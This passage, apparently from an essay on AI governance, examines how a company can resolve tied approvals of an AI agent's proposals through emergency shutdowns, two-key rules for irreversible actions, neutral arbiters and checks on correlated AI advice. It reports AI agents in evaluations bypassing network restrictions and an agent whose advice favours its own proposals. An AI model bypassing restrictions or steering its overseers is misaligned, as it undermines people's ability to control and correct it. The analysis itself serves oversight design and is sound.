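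It's safer to decide in advance what happens in an emergency. Stock exchanges do this with rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. The company could let either department take the payment system offline for two hours while the neutral decides whether to extend the shutdown. Both departments would be tempted to call ordinary matters urgent, so someone should review claims of urgency afterwards and suspend the shutdown right of any department that abuses it.

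### An irreversible decision

If Operations wants the agent to permanently delete ten years of customer records, a tied vote should block the deletion, because the company can still approve it next month but can't recover the records once they are deleted. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that irreversible decisions should require "two keys" or not happen at all. They count letting an AI system act faster than people can respond among these decisions, since nobody could stop it in time.

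Refusing can also have irreversible consequences. If the records contain evidence of a fault in a medical device and the agent proposes warning patients, some patients could die during a month's delay. The company therefore has to consider what it could undo after either approving or refusing the proposal.

A side that keeps resubmitting a proposal can eventually overcome a veto, just as it can eventually win a coin toss. If Operations has a 10% chance each month of persuading one tired opponent, it has a 72% chance of succeeding within a year. A side should resubmit a refused proposal only with new evidence.

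### A shutdown that either side can order

The company might let either department shut down the agent but require both to agree before restarting it. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) studies rules that let a minority change the status quo. For example, a fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a roll-call vote, which puts members on record but doesn't decide the outcome. A right to shut down the agent has a much larger effect if the other department can't restart it alone.

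Suppose each department has a 5% chance of ordering an unnecessary shutdown in any month when the agent is running, and the two have a 50% chance each month of agreeing to restart it. The agent would then be out of service about a sixth of the time. Either department could also refuse to restart the agent until the other made an unrelated concession, much as TransPerfect's founders held up each other's plans.

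If the shutdown ended automatically after 48 hours, these mistakes would keep the agent out of service less than 1% of the time. But 48 hours may be too short to understand a serious problem. When AI agents in OpenAI's evaluations bypassed network restrictions in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

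They propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. One worried department could then act immediately but couldn't keep the agent offline indefinitely. The agent could also run with fewer permissions while the neutral party investigates. The shutdown also has to work technically, and Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI system's own judgment.

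### A neutral who uses the same AI advice

Suppose the neutral asks the company's agent whether to approve each tied proposal. The agent made all 20 proposals, so it will probably recommend approving them all. A neutral who follows its advice approves all 20, including the four bad ones. Ties then lead to approval, and whoever sets the agent's goals influences the neutral's rulings.

Consulting a rival company's model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of which of two answers was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

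*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation. With *n* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.56, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges when they assessed whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Unanimity among AI advisers is therefore much weaker evidence for a proposal than it appears.

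Shared advice can also hide disagreements. In a very small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If all four approvers read the same AI summary, the company may have fewer than 20 ties without making better decisions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) adds that anyone who learns to manipulate one widely used model can influence everyone who relies on it.

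But people don't always adopt an AI system's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It detected no effect of AI bias on the forecasts of an experienced online community, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, and a neutral with less expertise might rely more on AI advice.

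The UK Parliament's human rights committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers need permission, power and time to act on that view. The neutral and the approvers should therefore each record a first opinion before reading any AI advice.

### Combining the devices

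Since no single device suits every case, the company could use several in order:

1. A tied proposal stays refused for the time being.
2. The two department heads have one working day to reach an agreement.
3. If they don't, a neutral whom both departments appointed has one more day to decide whether the proposal meets a written safety standard.

Irreversible actions would never reach the neutral, because they would need the consent of both departments. Urgent ones would follow the emergency rule.

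Suppose five of the 20 ties concern irreversible actions that Operations supports, and these stay refused. The department heads settle five others, and the neutral rules on the remaining ten, siding with Operations 60% of the time. Security wins nine ties, including the five refusals, Operations wins six, and the heads agree on five. The neutral's lean now gives Operations one extra win a month instead of two.

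Operations gains little from creating ties under this arrangement, because its proposals still have to meet the standard. Security can still block irreversible actions by creating ties, which is a drawback of requiring both departments' consent.

A narrow remit makes it less important who chose the neutral, as it does with an expert. Most qualified people would agree about whether the agent has tested a backup and can undo a change within an hour. But a proposal can meet the standard and still be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. The neutral should be able to send such a proposal back to both departments, which would then have to agree on it.

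Reviewing every tie may also take more time than it is worth. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the benefit of more thorough evaluation against its cost to work out how much agreement a committee should require. A proposal to change the color of a button doesn't justify two days of senior people's time, so the company could settle trivial, reversible ties with a coin flip and save the neutral for the rest.

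### How one department could still gain control

Operations could gain power by controlling the agenda if it gives the agent its instructions. It could have the agent divide one irreversible change into ten small ones that each look reversible. Forethought suggests requiring more sign-offs for AI research projects that use more computing power, and a department could avoid that rule by splitting up a project. To prevent this, the company would have to count related proposals together.

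If Security could label any proposal irreversible, it could block all 15 that Operations supports. So the departments should agree in advance on a list of irreversible actions and let the neutral settle disputes about it.

An agent can also make far more proposals than people can review. If it made 1,000 a month and the same share ended in ties, a neutral would have 200 to settle. A neutral who could handle only 50 would have to leave the other 150 refused, which favors Security, or approve them with little scrutiny, which favors Operations. Limiting how many proposals each department can submit would help, as long as emergencies don't count toward the limit.

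A department could submit a proposal when the neutral is on vacation, or withhold evidence until an hour before the deadline. The neutral therefore needs a deputy, and the time limit should start only when the evidence is complete. Someone other than the two departments should decide whether it is complete, since either department could delay a ruling by asking for more evidence.

The neutral's pay and term also need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay their outside supervisors through a common fund run by an independent body. Similarly, the two departments could have the board set the neutral's pay and term, and could require both departments' consent to dismiss the neutral early.

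Unlike equal owners, the departments have a common boss, the chief executive. A chief executive who can replace all four approvers, merge the departments or rewrite the rule for ties has control whichever device the company uses. A board could reserve those powers for itself, but it would have to be independent of the chief executive.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that some are harder to remove because outsiders have a say in them. For example, a government that buys an AI system can't change the developer's terms of service by itself. The company could put its approval rules in a contract with a major customer or insurer, so that it would need an outsider's consent to change them. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that such contracts are weakest when they matter most, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure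 or move the work to another country. They conclude that lasting oversight of the most powerful AI systems will need legislation.
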